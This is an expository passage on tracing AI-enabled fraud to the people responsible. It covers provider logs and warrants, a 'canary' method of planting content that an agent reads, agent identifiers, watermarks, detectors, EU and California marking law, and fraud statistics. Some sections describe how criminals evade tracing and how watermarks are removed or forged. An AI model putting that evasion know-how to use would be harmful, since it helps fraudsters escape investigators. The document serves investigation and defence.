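Investigators need a link outside the provider's records to connect a cluster of accounts to a known group. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), OpenAI saw users who were developing malware post evidence of it in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), text from one cluster appeared on the social media accounts of Rybar, a network of Russian origin, and on other accounts with no open connection to it. OpenAI could make these links because it knew what its model had written and could search for it in public. It could not have done the same for a telephone call to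 Margaret, because the call left nothing to search.

The conclusions are hedged. The accounts in the first case "likely originated in China", and those in the malware case "appear to be affiliated" with criminal groups. A provider can reasonably ban an account on that much evidence, because a customer banned by mistake loses only a subscription. A criminal court would need a person's name and much more certainty. The published cases include only misuse that the provider detected, so they cannot show what share goes undetected.

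Banned users can come back or spread their work across several providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports, and it may involve several AI models at different stages. Each provider then has only part of the record, which may not be enough to recognise a crime.

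### From an account to a name

If the police already know the account, the rules are fairly clear. OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests requires American police to have at least a subpoena for an account's details and a warrant for its conversations. OpenAI will preserve data for 90 days on request, and for another 90 if asked again, so police need not lose evidence to the 30-day limit during a slow inquiry. Police in other countries often have to go through treaty channels. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional.

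The harder requirement is that the request "unambiguously identify" the account. Police who know only what an AI system did to someone cannot meet it. Private claimants face the same difficulty. OpenAI warns them that it may be unable to find an account from a name, a network address or a phone number alone, so the phone number Margaret has may not be enough.

Investigators who don't know which account was used can ask the provider which one produced a given text, and they have done so at least once. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses what was then the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. The government asked OpenAI which account had produced that text,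 and the company returned a spreadsheet. The police arrested a suspect, but Pfefferkorn did not know what the spreadsheet contained, so the case does not prove that OpenAI's records identified anyone. It does show that a victim or an undercover officer can sometimes supply the text needed to look for the account. Pfefferkorn thought a false match very unlikely, because the replies were long and specific.

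Such requests were rare at the time. OpenAI reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. The law is still developing. Stanford CIS (2026), a centre at Stanford Law School, inferred from the statutes cited in a Homeland Security agent's affidavit that the government regards ChatGPT conversations as stored electronic communications, like email held by a provider.

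### Where the trail stops

An account may be registered to an invented person. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors* describes a malware campaign whose members opened accounts with temporary email addresses and used each account for a single session, to make one small improvement to the malware. A ban barely hinders such users, and the provider's records lead to an abandoned email address.

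An account holder may also be real and innocent. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has seen involved business customers' stolen credentials. In such cases, the records lead to a company that is a victim, and investigators who don't go on to investigate the theft will blame the wrong party.

Tracing an act takes another step when the user reached the model through a reseller. If a firm builds a chatbot on a model it reaches through an API, the provider's records may show only the firm's account for every conversation. Only the firm can identify the user, provided that it kept a record. Anthropic lets business customers send it profiles of their end customers, which could help identify users, but a reseller that caters to criminals would have no reason to send them. Large cloud companies also resell access. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, Amazon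 handles the data, so an investigator may need to ask Amazon rather than Anthropic.

When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no provider has a record of its use, so investigators must rely on other traces, such as payments, phone numbers and network traffic.

### Planting something for the provider to find

*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to connect the victim's evidence with the provider's when an agent depends on a provider's model. An agent has to read the outside world before it can act on it, and what it reads normally passes through the model and into the provider's logs. Someone who can put distinctive content, which the paper calls a canary, in front of the agent can therefore ask the provider to search its logs for that content.

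Suppose that Margaret's caller was an AI agent, and that it is still telephoning pensioners in her town. The procedure would go like this:

1. Victims report the calls to an authority, such as the police or a phone company's abuse team, which works out how to reach the agent. Here an officer can pose as a pensioner and take the next call.
2. The authority draws up a long list of ordinary properties that a conversation might have, picks a few at random and keeps the choice secret. The officer might have to sound impatient, answer questions with questions and keep returning to the subject of a neighbour's dog.
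3. The officer works these properties into the call and notes the time.
4. The authority sends the chosen properties to every participating provider, with a narrow window of time around the call.
5. Each provider counts how many of the properties appear in each session that was active in the window. It lists the sessions that reach a set threshold, with the best matches at the top.
6. The provider reviews the list and can warn or suspend an account holder, or it can pass the result to the authority, which may then seek a court order for the customer's name.

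If the agent's owner is not trying to hide, a simple code can replace tone, subject and layout as the thing the provider searches for. A shop troubled by a faulty price-checking agent could put a reference number such as RMA-7T4Q19 on its page, and the provider would search its records for that exact string. In the paper's tests with unfiltered input, the search recovered every code planted in conversations and in server responses. Codes can get lost when software summarises a page before the model reads it. They also fail if the owner rewrites everything the agent receives, so the procedure relies on tone, subject and layout when the owner may be evading it.

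An agent that nobody can contact is harder to trace. The authority has to guess where it will go next and plant the content there in advance, with a device that records when the agent reads it. A wrong guess produces no evidence, but it does not incriminate anyone either. The method also works only if the agent is still active. If it made one call and stopped, the officer would have no second conversation in which to plant content. A long and unusual passage from the original exchange might work instead, much as the text did in the ChatGPT warrant.

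### How many innocent accounts would match

The researchers tested planted properties in three settings. They generated 200,000 artificial conversations of twelve turns each and rewrote one of the human's turns for every property they planted. They also planted properties in web pages from a public archive and compared them with about 200,000 untouched pages. For cyberattacks, they built an agent that tried to break into fifteen practice websites, and planted properties in the pages it read.

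The table shows the results with five planted properties and no attempt at evasion. Recovery is the share of marked sessions that the search found, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmarked sessions that it wrongly matched. The last column gives the number of false matches expected among 10,000 innocent sessions at that rate.

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Recovery | False-positive rate | False matches among 10,000 innocent sessions |
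|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Cyberattacks | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |

If the conversation behind the act were among 10,000 unrelated ones, the search would probably find it, but as one of about 151 matches, so any given match would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being the right one. On the web the chance would be about 1 in 1,100. A stricter threshold, which required all five properties on a web page, cut false positives to 2.0 per cent, or 200 sessions in 10,000, but also cut recovery to 86.3 per cent. A large provider may have far more than 10,000 sessions active in the window. With a million, even the lower rate for conversations would give 15,000 false matches.

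The search therefore produces a list of leads. Its designers present it that way and compare it to the alarms that security teams already sort through. An authority could shorten the list by repeating the procedure with newly drawn properties. If errors in the two rounds were independent, about 2 in 10,000 accounts with one innocent conversation in each window would match both times (0.015 × 0.015), while the guilty account would match both times about 93 per cent of the time. These figures are calculations that have not been tested. Repeating the search would also not clear large customers. A business that runs 1,000 conversations in every window would produce about 15 false matches each time, and would stay on the list however often the police tried. A guilty user who reached the model through that business would be hard to tell from its ordinary customers.

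The method can be expected to do worse in practice. The test dialogues were artificial, and the false-positive rate for cyberattacks is based on only 150 sessions. In the web and cyber tests, the marked material was longer than the unmarked, so the detector may have done well partly because it had more text. Deliberate evasion lowers recovery, slightly in some settings and severely in others, though it tends to make the agent worse at its task. The method also assumes that the provider is honest and has kept the relevant data. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider may have nothing to search unless its software can search the customer's own storage.

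### Identifying agents and customers in advance

Governments and companies could require this link in advance instead of reconstructing it after a crime. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that every agent carry a unique identifier that others can verify, and credentials showing who authorised it and for what. The credentials should expire, and the agent should not be able to pass them on. Website operators could then check whom they were dealing with, investigators could link an action to an agent, and someone could step in if the agent malfunctioned.

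Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so an identifier for the model is not enough to show which agent acted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises giving each running copy its own identifier and keeping a log of its actions, intermediate results and messages to other agents. Even a complete log may not settle who is responsible for the harm. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that one firm may develop the model, another build the agent and a third deploy it, and that each knows things the others do not. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests assigning accountability to particular roles in advance, so that it does not depend entirely on finding a single culprit afterwards.

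Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues more generally for building such systems. Employers and clients traditionally control the people who act for them by monitoring them and penalising misconduct, but Kolt doubts that this will work for software that acts at superhuman speed and scale. In November 2025, however, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that identity schemes for agents were too early in their development to tell whether they would work at scale.

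Criminals will not voluntarily register their agents for identifiers, so identifiers will deter them only if websites, banks and phone companies turn away agents that lack one. This would also shut out harmless agents whose owners had not registered. Where services require them, identifiers could be used to trace agents running on private machines, which providers' logs cannot do.

Identity checks on customers make it more likely that an account leads to a real person, though they do not help investigators find the right account. Anthropic already limits its Mythos models to organisations it has vetted. Vetting a few thousand laboratories and security firms is much easier than checking hundreds of millions of ordinary users, some of whom would use stolen or borrowed documents. Regulators could enforce a duty to run such checks even if they caught no criminals, as with the European duty to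 keep models secure.

### The privacy cost

A system that can trace a criminal's conversation with an AI can also trace everyone else's. Pfefferkorn argues that if a company stores user data in a form it can read, governments will eventually ask for it, and will ask more often once they learn that the company complies. A particular worry is the "reverse prompt warrant", Pfefferkorn's term for a warrant that seeks everyone who typed certain words, whereas police normally start with a suspect and look for evidence. Police have already served such warrants on Google for search terms, and a search for a street address may come from an arsonist, a party guest or someone delivering a pizza. Prompts can reveal more than searches do, and the next request might concern a protest or an abortion.

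The canary procedure answers part of this objection. The provider runs the search itself, the authority does not see unrelated sessions, and ordinary customers do not have to register or identify themselves. The procedure's designers also want providers to accept requests only from authorised bodies, log each request, and review matches before acting on them. But at the error rates above, that review could mean reading a thousand innocent people's sessions to find one guilty person's. The designers leave providers and authorities to choose a threshold that suits the consequences of a mistake. Many more false matches are acceptable when the result is a warning to an account holder than when it is a police raid.

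A provider can also protect its users by making itself unable to hand over their records. Google stopped storing Android users' location history after receiving many warrants for it, and Pfefferkorn asks what technical changes would let OpenAI do the same with prompts. Such a change would protect people who commit fraud as much as it protects protesters. Zero-retention contracts already have a similar effect for businesses, so how much investigators can trace depends partly on what retention terms large customers will accept.

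The objection is stronger against identity schemes for agents, because they identify people who have done nothing suspicious. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), companies that sell such schemes treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement and tie each agent to a verified person or organisation. The paper disputes that accountability requires this. It describes an alternative, which China has built into its national infrastructure, that divides the information needed to identify an agent's owner. For instance, one body might hold a list that matches agents to code numbers while another holds the list that matches code numbers to people, so that neither could identify an owner alone. This protection depends on the two bodies being independent. If one government can order both to hand over their lists, it can identify an agent's owner, even though the websites the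 agent visits cannot.

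## Marking and recognising AI-generated material

An AI provider's records are of little use to a victim who does not know which provider to ask. AI-generated material sometimes carries a mark or a recognisable trace of the system that made it, which can help to show that AI played a part in a harm and to identify the provider. This evidence seldom leads any further along the tracing chain.

Investigators can look for four kinds of evidence. Signed metadata is a statement of origin attached to a file. A watermark is a statistical signal in the content itself. A model fingerprint is either a pattern that a model leaves in its output by accident or a digest of each output that the provider stores for later comparison. A detector is a program that examines content with no known mark and estimates whether AI made it.

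| Method | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | The holder of a particular company's key signed this exact file | Almost nothing |
| Watermark | The content came from a system that adds this mark, unless someone forged it | Little, since many systems add no mark and marks can fade |
| Model fingerprint | A particular known model probably made it | It resembles none of the known models or stored outputs |
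| Detector | Some AI system probably made it | A person may have made it |

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file next to its content, such as the date of a photograph. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard that uses digital signatures to make such edits detectable. Only the signer's private key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the linked public key.

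An image generator that follows the standard signs a picture like this:

1. It writes a record of the picture's origin, such as the name of the generator and the time.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone altered the picture.
3. It signs the record and the hash with the provider's private key.
4. It attaches all of this to the file, with a certificate in which a recognised authority confirms whose key it is.

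To verify the picture, a program checks that a trusted authority issued the certificate, then uses the public key to confirm that nobody has changed the record. Finally, it recalculates the picture's hash and compares it with the signed one. If someone has moved the record to a different picture, the hashes will not match.

A picture that passes these checks carries a record signed with the provider's key. The record may still be false, because the signer may have lied or someone else may have signed it with a stolen key. The European Union's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) asks companies that adopt it to keep their private keys confidential. It makes an exception for software that runs on a customer's own machine, where the company may be unable to protect a key.

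Missing metadata is almost no evidence of whether an image is AI-generated, because most genuine photographs never had a signed record and many AI images lose theirs. A screenshot, for example, is a new file without the old record. If, to use invented figures, 950 of 1,000 genuine photographs and 900 of 1,000 AI images in circulation have no signed record, a picture without one has a 49 per cent chance of being AI-generated (900 out of 1,850), compared with 50 per cent before anyone checked.

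### How a text watermark works

Plain text has nowhere to attach metadata, so a mark has to be in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) published an influential method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. The watermark adds two steps before each pick:

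1. A random number generator, set by the previous token and a secret key, splits the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part. The green part is a fraction γ of the whole.
2. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.

If the model gives one green word and one red word a 50 per cent chance each, a bonus of 2 raises the green word's chance to about 88 per cent. The same bonus for green words lowers a red word's chance only from 99.9 to about 99.3 per cent. The text therefore stays readable, but the mark is weak where only one next word is sensible, as in a quotation or much computer code.

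To check a text, someone with the key reconstructs the splits and counts the green words. In a text of T words that nobody marked, about γT should be green by chance. If G of them are green, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which measures how far the count lies above its expected value, in standard deviations. For 200 words, an even split (γ = 0.5) and 130 green words, z is 30 divided by 7.07, or about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 times, if the usual bell-curve approximation holds. Text that repeats itself can break the approximation, because each repetition counts the same coincidence again.

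The result depends heavily on the length of the text. In the table, the share of green words stays at 65 per cent and only the number of words changes.

| Words | Green words | z | False matches per million unmarked texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | about 29,000 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | about 1,350 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | about 11 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | about 0.001 |

A fraudster's text message is usually nearer to 40 words than 400. Editing a text has a similar effect to shortening it. If someone replaces half of the 200 words and the replacements are green only by chance, the expected count falls to 115 and z to 2.1. About 17,000 unmarked texts in a million would score at least that high. The actual drop would be larger, because each new word also changes the split for the word after it.

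### Watermarks in use

Google's SynthID is one of the best-known watermarks in commercial use, with versions for text, images, audio and video. For text, it runs a kind of knockout tournament among candidate tokens, in which secret random functions decide the winners. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) compared nearly 20 million marked and unmarked responses from Google's Gemini and found no meaningful difference in how users rated them. A provider can therefore mark text at scale without lowering user satisfaction. The comparison did not measure how often the watermark survives editing, and Google warns in its guidance that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce a detector's confidence.

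Images and sound have more room for a signal, but their watermarks also fail against determined attackers. Kassis and Hengartner, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo, reported in 2025 that an attacker could cut the detection rate of even the most resistant image watermark they tested to 43 per cent. Watermarks would still expose some careless offenders, but careful ones would be more likely to escape.

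Someone might also copy a watermark onto a genuine recording so that people dismiss it as fake or blame a particular company for it. Bontcheva and colleagues list both copying and removal among the attacks that providers should test for. They also note that open access to a detector can sometimes weaken the watermark, since an attacker can use it to check each attempt. Investigators should therefore be as careful with a surprising match as with a missing one.

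The call to Margaret would have transmitted sound, not a file, so any signed metadata would have been lost. But a watermark in the sound might have survived into a voicemail. Bontcheva and colleagues expect marks to withstand playback and re-recording as far as technically feasible. If the watermark survived, the police could learn which company's system made the voice and send that company a request.

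None of this helps if the caller's software added no mark. Anyone who runs an open-weight model at home can use a program that does not add one.

### Fingerprints and detectors

Models also leave unintended traces in their text. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) had written a text. It was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. Much of the pattern survived when another model rewrote or translated the text.

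The test was easier than an investigation because one of the five models had always written the text. If a sixth model, or a person, had written it, the classifier would still have named one of the five. Many people also fine-tune open-weight models, which may change the pattern. Such a fingerprint helps in deciding which provider to ask first, but it is weak proof that the provider's model was responsible.

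A stored fingerprint is more exact. The provider keeps a digest of each image or recording it generates and checks suspicious material against these digests. It can log text directly. Bontcheva and colleagues make both measures optional and do not accept them as a substitute for marks. Under the code, a provider that chooses them may store only the output and must let users control what it logs and for how long. A fraudster could presumably use that control to limit the record. The code creates no general commitment to log or retain prompts.

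Detectors don't need a mark or a record, so they can be used on the output of open-weight models. Their error rates vary widely. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven early detectors on human-written essays from an English-language test. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61.3 per cent of these essays as AI-generated, but they misclassified few essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors looked for predictable wording, which people often use when writing in a second language.

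Newer products do much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one and found that the best, Pangram, had near-zero false-positive and false-negative rates. About ten months later, Bontcheva and colleagues still judged that forensic detectors were not mature enough to meet the European standard. The two assessments are compatible because Jabarian and Imas tested only text, while the standard also covers pictures, sound and video and requires resistance to deliberate attack. A good result also applies only to the models and kinds of writing tested, and new models arrive every few weeks.

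Even a very accurate detector can show only whether AI wrote a letter. Millions of people use AI to polish honest letters, so a positive result is not evidence of fraud.

### From the model to the person

All four methods usually show that a model made something, or which model did, but they do not show who asked for it. Every customer of a voice service would produce recordings with the same watermark, so the mark in Margaret's voicemail would rule out other companies' customers but would not identify which of this company's customers was responsible. To find the account, the police would still need the provider's logs. The canary procedure in *Who Owns This Agent?* searches those logs for content that investigators have planted, whereas a watermark goes in the opposite direction, from the model to the victim.

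A provider could instead give every account its own mark. The large advantage over logs is that the victim would have the evidence and it would not expire. Margaret's voicemail would still contain the account's mark after the provider had deleted its logs.

Tracing text to an account is difficult because the provider has to compare each suspicious passage with every account. Suppose it has 100 million accounts, each with its own secret split of the vocabulary. A 200-word passage with 130 green words has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of matching any given innocent account, so it would match about 1,100 of them. To expect only one false match per hundred searches, the provider would need z to be about 6.4, which takes a passage of about 450 words at the same share of green words. Few fraudulent messages are that long, though an investigator could combine several from the same sender.

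An account mark can also lead to the wrong person even when the match is correct. If a designer generates a picture of a shopkeeper for a client's website and a fraudster copies it for a fake shop, the mark identifies the designer. Stolen accounts and resellers would cause the same problems as they do with logs.

Marks that link AI-generated material to a user's account would do the most harm to people who have done nothing wrong. If a dissident used AI to improve a pamphlet, anyone who could read the mark, or force the provider to read it, could trace the pamphlet to the dissident's account. The mark would be permanent, whereas a log could expose the dissident only until the provider deleted it.

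### Marking duties in the European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. According to *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026. Both dates have passed. Article 50 also requires those who use AI to make deepfakes, or to write published text on matters of public interest, to label the result, with some exceptions.

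The code of practice is voluntary and explains how providers can comply. Its drafters concluded that no single technique is good enough for most content, so images, audio and video need both signed metadata and a watermark. Ordinary text needs only a watermark, and very short text needs none, which exempts many of the messages that fraudsters send. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories by 18 November, 103 of which had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

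Several parts of the code would help an investigator. Signatories must let the police, journalists and researchers use their detection tools for free, with no limit on the number of requests. The tools must also offer results as a signed file with a time and a hash of the material, which makes it easier to show later what someone tested and when. An investigator with an unexplained recording may now have to try one company's tool after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt a way to avoid this, such as a shared tool or a public signal in the content that shows which tool to use.

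The code sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their marks against internal benchmarks, subject to regulators' review. Companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts, because a weak result could mislead the public. The code encourages companies to record the company, the system and the time in the metadata, but asks them to leave out privacy-sensitive information. A signatory can therefore fully comply without making any user easier to identify.

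### Marking duties in California

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and the state rewrote it eight weeks later. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the amending law, SB 1000, applied immediately and removed a threshold of one million monthly users. With some exemptions, the act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California. It no longer requires providers to offer users a visible label. A hidden mark is still compulsory for images, audio and video, but Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that the act does not apply to text. State and local authorities can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

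SB 1000 requires the hidden mark to contain the provider's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier (CalMatters, 2026). The provider must also offer a free tool that reads the mark. The tool may not reveal personal information unless the person has expressly agreed.

The unique identifier could be a compromise between an anonymous mark and an account mark. The public would see a meaningless number that only the provider could connect to an account. The police could then obtain the customer's name with a court order, without searching anyone else's conversations. But the disclosure rules do not require the provider to record which account received which number. If the provider keeps no such record, or deletes it after 30 days, the police cannot identify the customer from the number.

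### Whether platforms keep the marks

A mark helps only if it reaches the person who needs it, and social media platforms have often failed to preserve or display marks. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look. The test used only one video, but the Post uploaded it the way such material usually reaches the public and did not try to hide its origin.

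The European code does little to change this, since it only encourages signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve metadata. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), part of the state's Business and Professions Code and amended in 2025, goes further. From 1 January 2027, it will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for standard provenance data and show users what it contains. It will also bar platforms from knowingly removing the data, as far as this is technically feasible. In August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis, lawmakers were considering another bill, AB 2713, which would rework these duties and protect the data when users download a file.

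From the same date, websites that host downloadable AI systems may not knowingly offer systems that don't add the required marks. This is one of the few marking rules aimed at open-weight models. People can avoid it by using a copy they already have or finding one on a foreign site, so it will work best against popular hosting sites.

The duty to look for marks covers social media, file-sharing services, search engines, and messaging services that let users send material to more than 100 people at once. It excludes telecommunications services, so Margaret's telephone company would not have to check the voice on the line for a watermark.

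## Fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first in the series to count complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364 of these (2.2 per cent of the total), with reported losses of $893 million (4.3 per cent).

### What victims notice

The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it contains a reference to artificial intelligence. The count therefore reflects what victims noticed or suspected, and investigators may never have confirmed that AI was involved. News reports can obscure this difference. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described $632 million of investment losses as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, but the FBI wrote only of a "reported AI-nexus".

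The count could be wrong in either direction. Someone who exchanged messages with a language model for two months may have thought it was a person, and so would not mention AI. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud do not realise how much AI was involved. But a victim of a bogus fund that promised to trade shares with AI would probably mention it, even if a person wrote the whole sales pitch. Scams like the one that caught Margaret, in which a relative seems to be in trouble, account for just over $5 million of the reported losses.

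Some victims do not notice the fraud. In Operation Level Up, FBI agents look for people who are paying into fake cryptocurrency investments and warn them. The agents reached 3,780 people in 2025, and 78 per cent of them did not know they were being deceived, so the first step in tracing the harm, noticing it, had failed while they were still losing money.

### How many frauds lead to a charge

The latest official fraud figures for England and Wales are in the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* (2025). They cover all fraud, with or without AI, in the year to March 2025. *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) leaves out fraud because a new reporting service replaced the old one in December 2025 and the police needed time to reconcile the two sets of data.

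| Year to March 2025 | Number | Share of recorded frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds recorded | 1,225,778 | 100% |
| Frauds referred to a police force | 50,715 | 4.1% |
| Frauds that ended in a charge or summons | 5,530 | 0.45% |

That is about one charge for every 222 recorded frauds, slightly higher than the 0.3 per cent chance of a sanction in the invented example that illustrated the deterrence formula. For crimes such as theft and violence, which the Home Office counts differently, the rate was 6.3 per cent. Many victims never report a fraud. The Crime Survey for England and Wales estimated more than 4 million frauds against individuals in the year to September 2025. On that estimate, the rate would be nearer to one charge for every 700 frauds.

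These rates are approximate because a charge recorded in one year may relate to a fraud from an earlier one, London's Metropolitan Police had trouble submitting its outcomes, and some agencies that investigate fraud do not have to report theirs. Correcting for these problems might change the figure of half a per cent, but the rate would still be low.

Most cases end before a detective sees them, because the national fraud bureau refers only cases with a viable lead to a police force. The Home Office explains that fraudsters often work anonymously, online and from abroad, and leave little tangible evidence.

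When police do investigate, they often identify a suspect. They closed 14,598 cases without identifying one, but in another 18,484, more than three times the number of charges, they had a suspect and could not proceed because the evidence was too weak or the victim did not support further action. So for the few frauds with a good lead, building a case strong enough for court is a greater obstacle than identifying a suspect. A watermark or a provider's log might help in some of these cases by adding evidence against a known suspect.

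The FBI's report has no equivalent table of outcomes. Its closest figure is a count of arrests in India, where local police working with the FBI made about 175 in 2025. That year, Americans filed more than 80,000 complaints about the two types of fraud most associated with call centres (fake technical support and impersonation of government officials). One cannot calculate a rate from these numbers, since the call centres are not all in India and one arrest can cover hundreds of victims. A raid near Delhi in December 2025 led to six arrests for frauds against more than 600 Americans.

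### How investigators find fraudsters

Payment records are often the best lead, and they can help recover stolen money even when they do not reveal a culprit. If a victim reports a bank transfer quickly, an FBI team asks the receiving bank to freeze the money. If the money has already moved, the team asks the next bank as well. In March 2025, an elderly home buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to an account named in a fraudulent email. The bank froze the account, and the team learned that other victims had also paid into it. The account's owner was a victim too, and had been told by fraudsters to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. The earlier freeze led the bank to question the transfer, and the sending bank recalled it.

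The team started 3,900 such cases in 2025, and banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58 per cent. But these cases were only about 0.4 per cent of all complaints, and because success depends so heavily on speed, victims who report later probably recover far less.

The cryptocurrency Bitcoin records every transfer on a public ledger, called the blockchain. The ledger identifies the parties only by their addresses, which are strings of characters without names. An investigator starts with the address that the victim paid and follows the coins from one address to the next, looking for addresses that the same person seems to control. If the coins reach an exchange that has checked its customers' identities, a court can order the exchange to name the account holder. Criminals try to obscure the route by splitting a sum among many addresses and later recombining it, which slows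 the analysis but does not erase the record of each transfer.

Technology companies' records have also helped police find fraudsters. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) reports that information from Meta identified the address of a Nigerian scam centre, which police raided within days. In India, Microsoft worked with British, American and Indian investigators to find a call centre that had contacted more than 100 people in Britain, who had lost over £390,000. In 2022, British police got access to the server of iSpoof, a website that let callers display a bank's telephone number, and its records led them to more than a hundred suspects among its users.

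The police can follow all of these trails without tracing the two links in the chain that concern AI. An AI company's logs could provide another trail, but so far the police have less experience with them than with bank and telephone records.

### The Prince Group case

In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*, the company held trafficked workers behind walls and barbed wire and forced them to befriend strangers online and talk them into fake cryptocurrency investments. The department accuses Chen of stealing billions of dollars. He has not stood trial on these charges.

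The prosecutors' account depends heavily on records they say Chen kept himself. Ledgers showed each compound's profits and which fraud its workers ran from which room. Other documents described "phone farms", which used thousands of telephones and millions of numbers to reach victims. A network in Brooklyn had moved millions of dollars from more than 250 victims.

The money had passed through scores of cryptocurrency addresses, and some of it went through the group's gambling and bitcoin-mining businesses. A blockchain records such movements but not who ordered them. Prosecutors say Chen personally held the private keys (the secret codes needed to spend the coins) to wallets containing 127,271 bitcoin, and kept diagrams of how his associates had laundered some of it. The bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, was already in American custody, and the government asked a court to let it keep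 it in the largest forfeiture action in the department's history.

The announcement contains no reference to AI. If Chen's workers used language models or fake video, the prosecutors did not need to prove it.

Reaching the suspects, the last link, has been harder. Cambodia arrested Chen on 6 January 2026 and sent him to China, not the United States, as Bahgat (2026) reported in *Cambodia extradites suspected crypto scam boss to China*. Chinese state television said the arrest was for fraud and illegal casinos, according to the Global Initiative (2026), which studies organised crime. An alleged associate, Li Xiong, followed in April, as Sasipornkarn (2026) reported in *Cambodia*.

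Chen's lawyers are also contesting the American claim to the bitcoin. MDF Law's *Prince Group and Chen Zhi’s $15 Billion Bitcoin Seizure Under Fire* describes a motion of 10 March 2026 in which the lawyers allege that the government misidentified images and left gaps in its account of how it obtained the coins. If the court finds the link between the coins and the frauds too weak, victims may get nothing from the coins.

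Other countries have pursued people and property linked to him. Britain froze London properties worth more than £125 million. The Star's *Singapore probing two men linked to Prince Group after US sanctions* (2026) put the assets seized by June at $465 million. On 5 November, Singapore arrested Chen Xiuling, a director of several companies that Chen Zhi is believed to own. *Woman linked to Cambodia-based scam syndicate Prince Holding Group to be charged* (Singh, 2026) reported that she would be charged.

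Even a conviction may not settle who gets the money. Qian Zhimin is in a British prison for laundering cryptocurrency. Yicai Global's *Tianjin Court to Hear USD5 Billion Crypto Asset Confiscation Case* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a Chinese court accepted a case in which prosecutors want to confiscate her alleged proceeds, including nearly 62,000 bitcoin.

Investigators could therefore trace an enormous fraud without tracing any AI, but doing so took several governments. A $15 billion target justifies that effort, but Margaret's $18,000 loss would not unless the police could connect it to many similar losses. IC3 tries to make such connections by grouping related complaints before referring them to investigators.

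### The Arup video call

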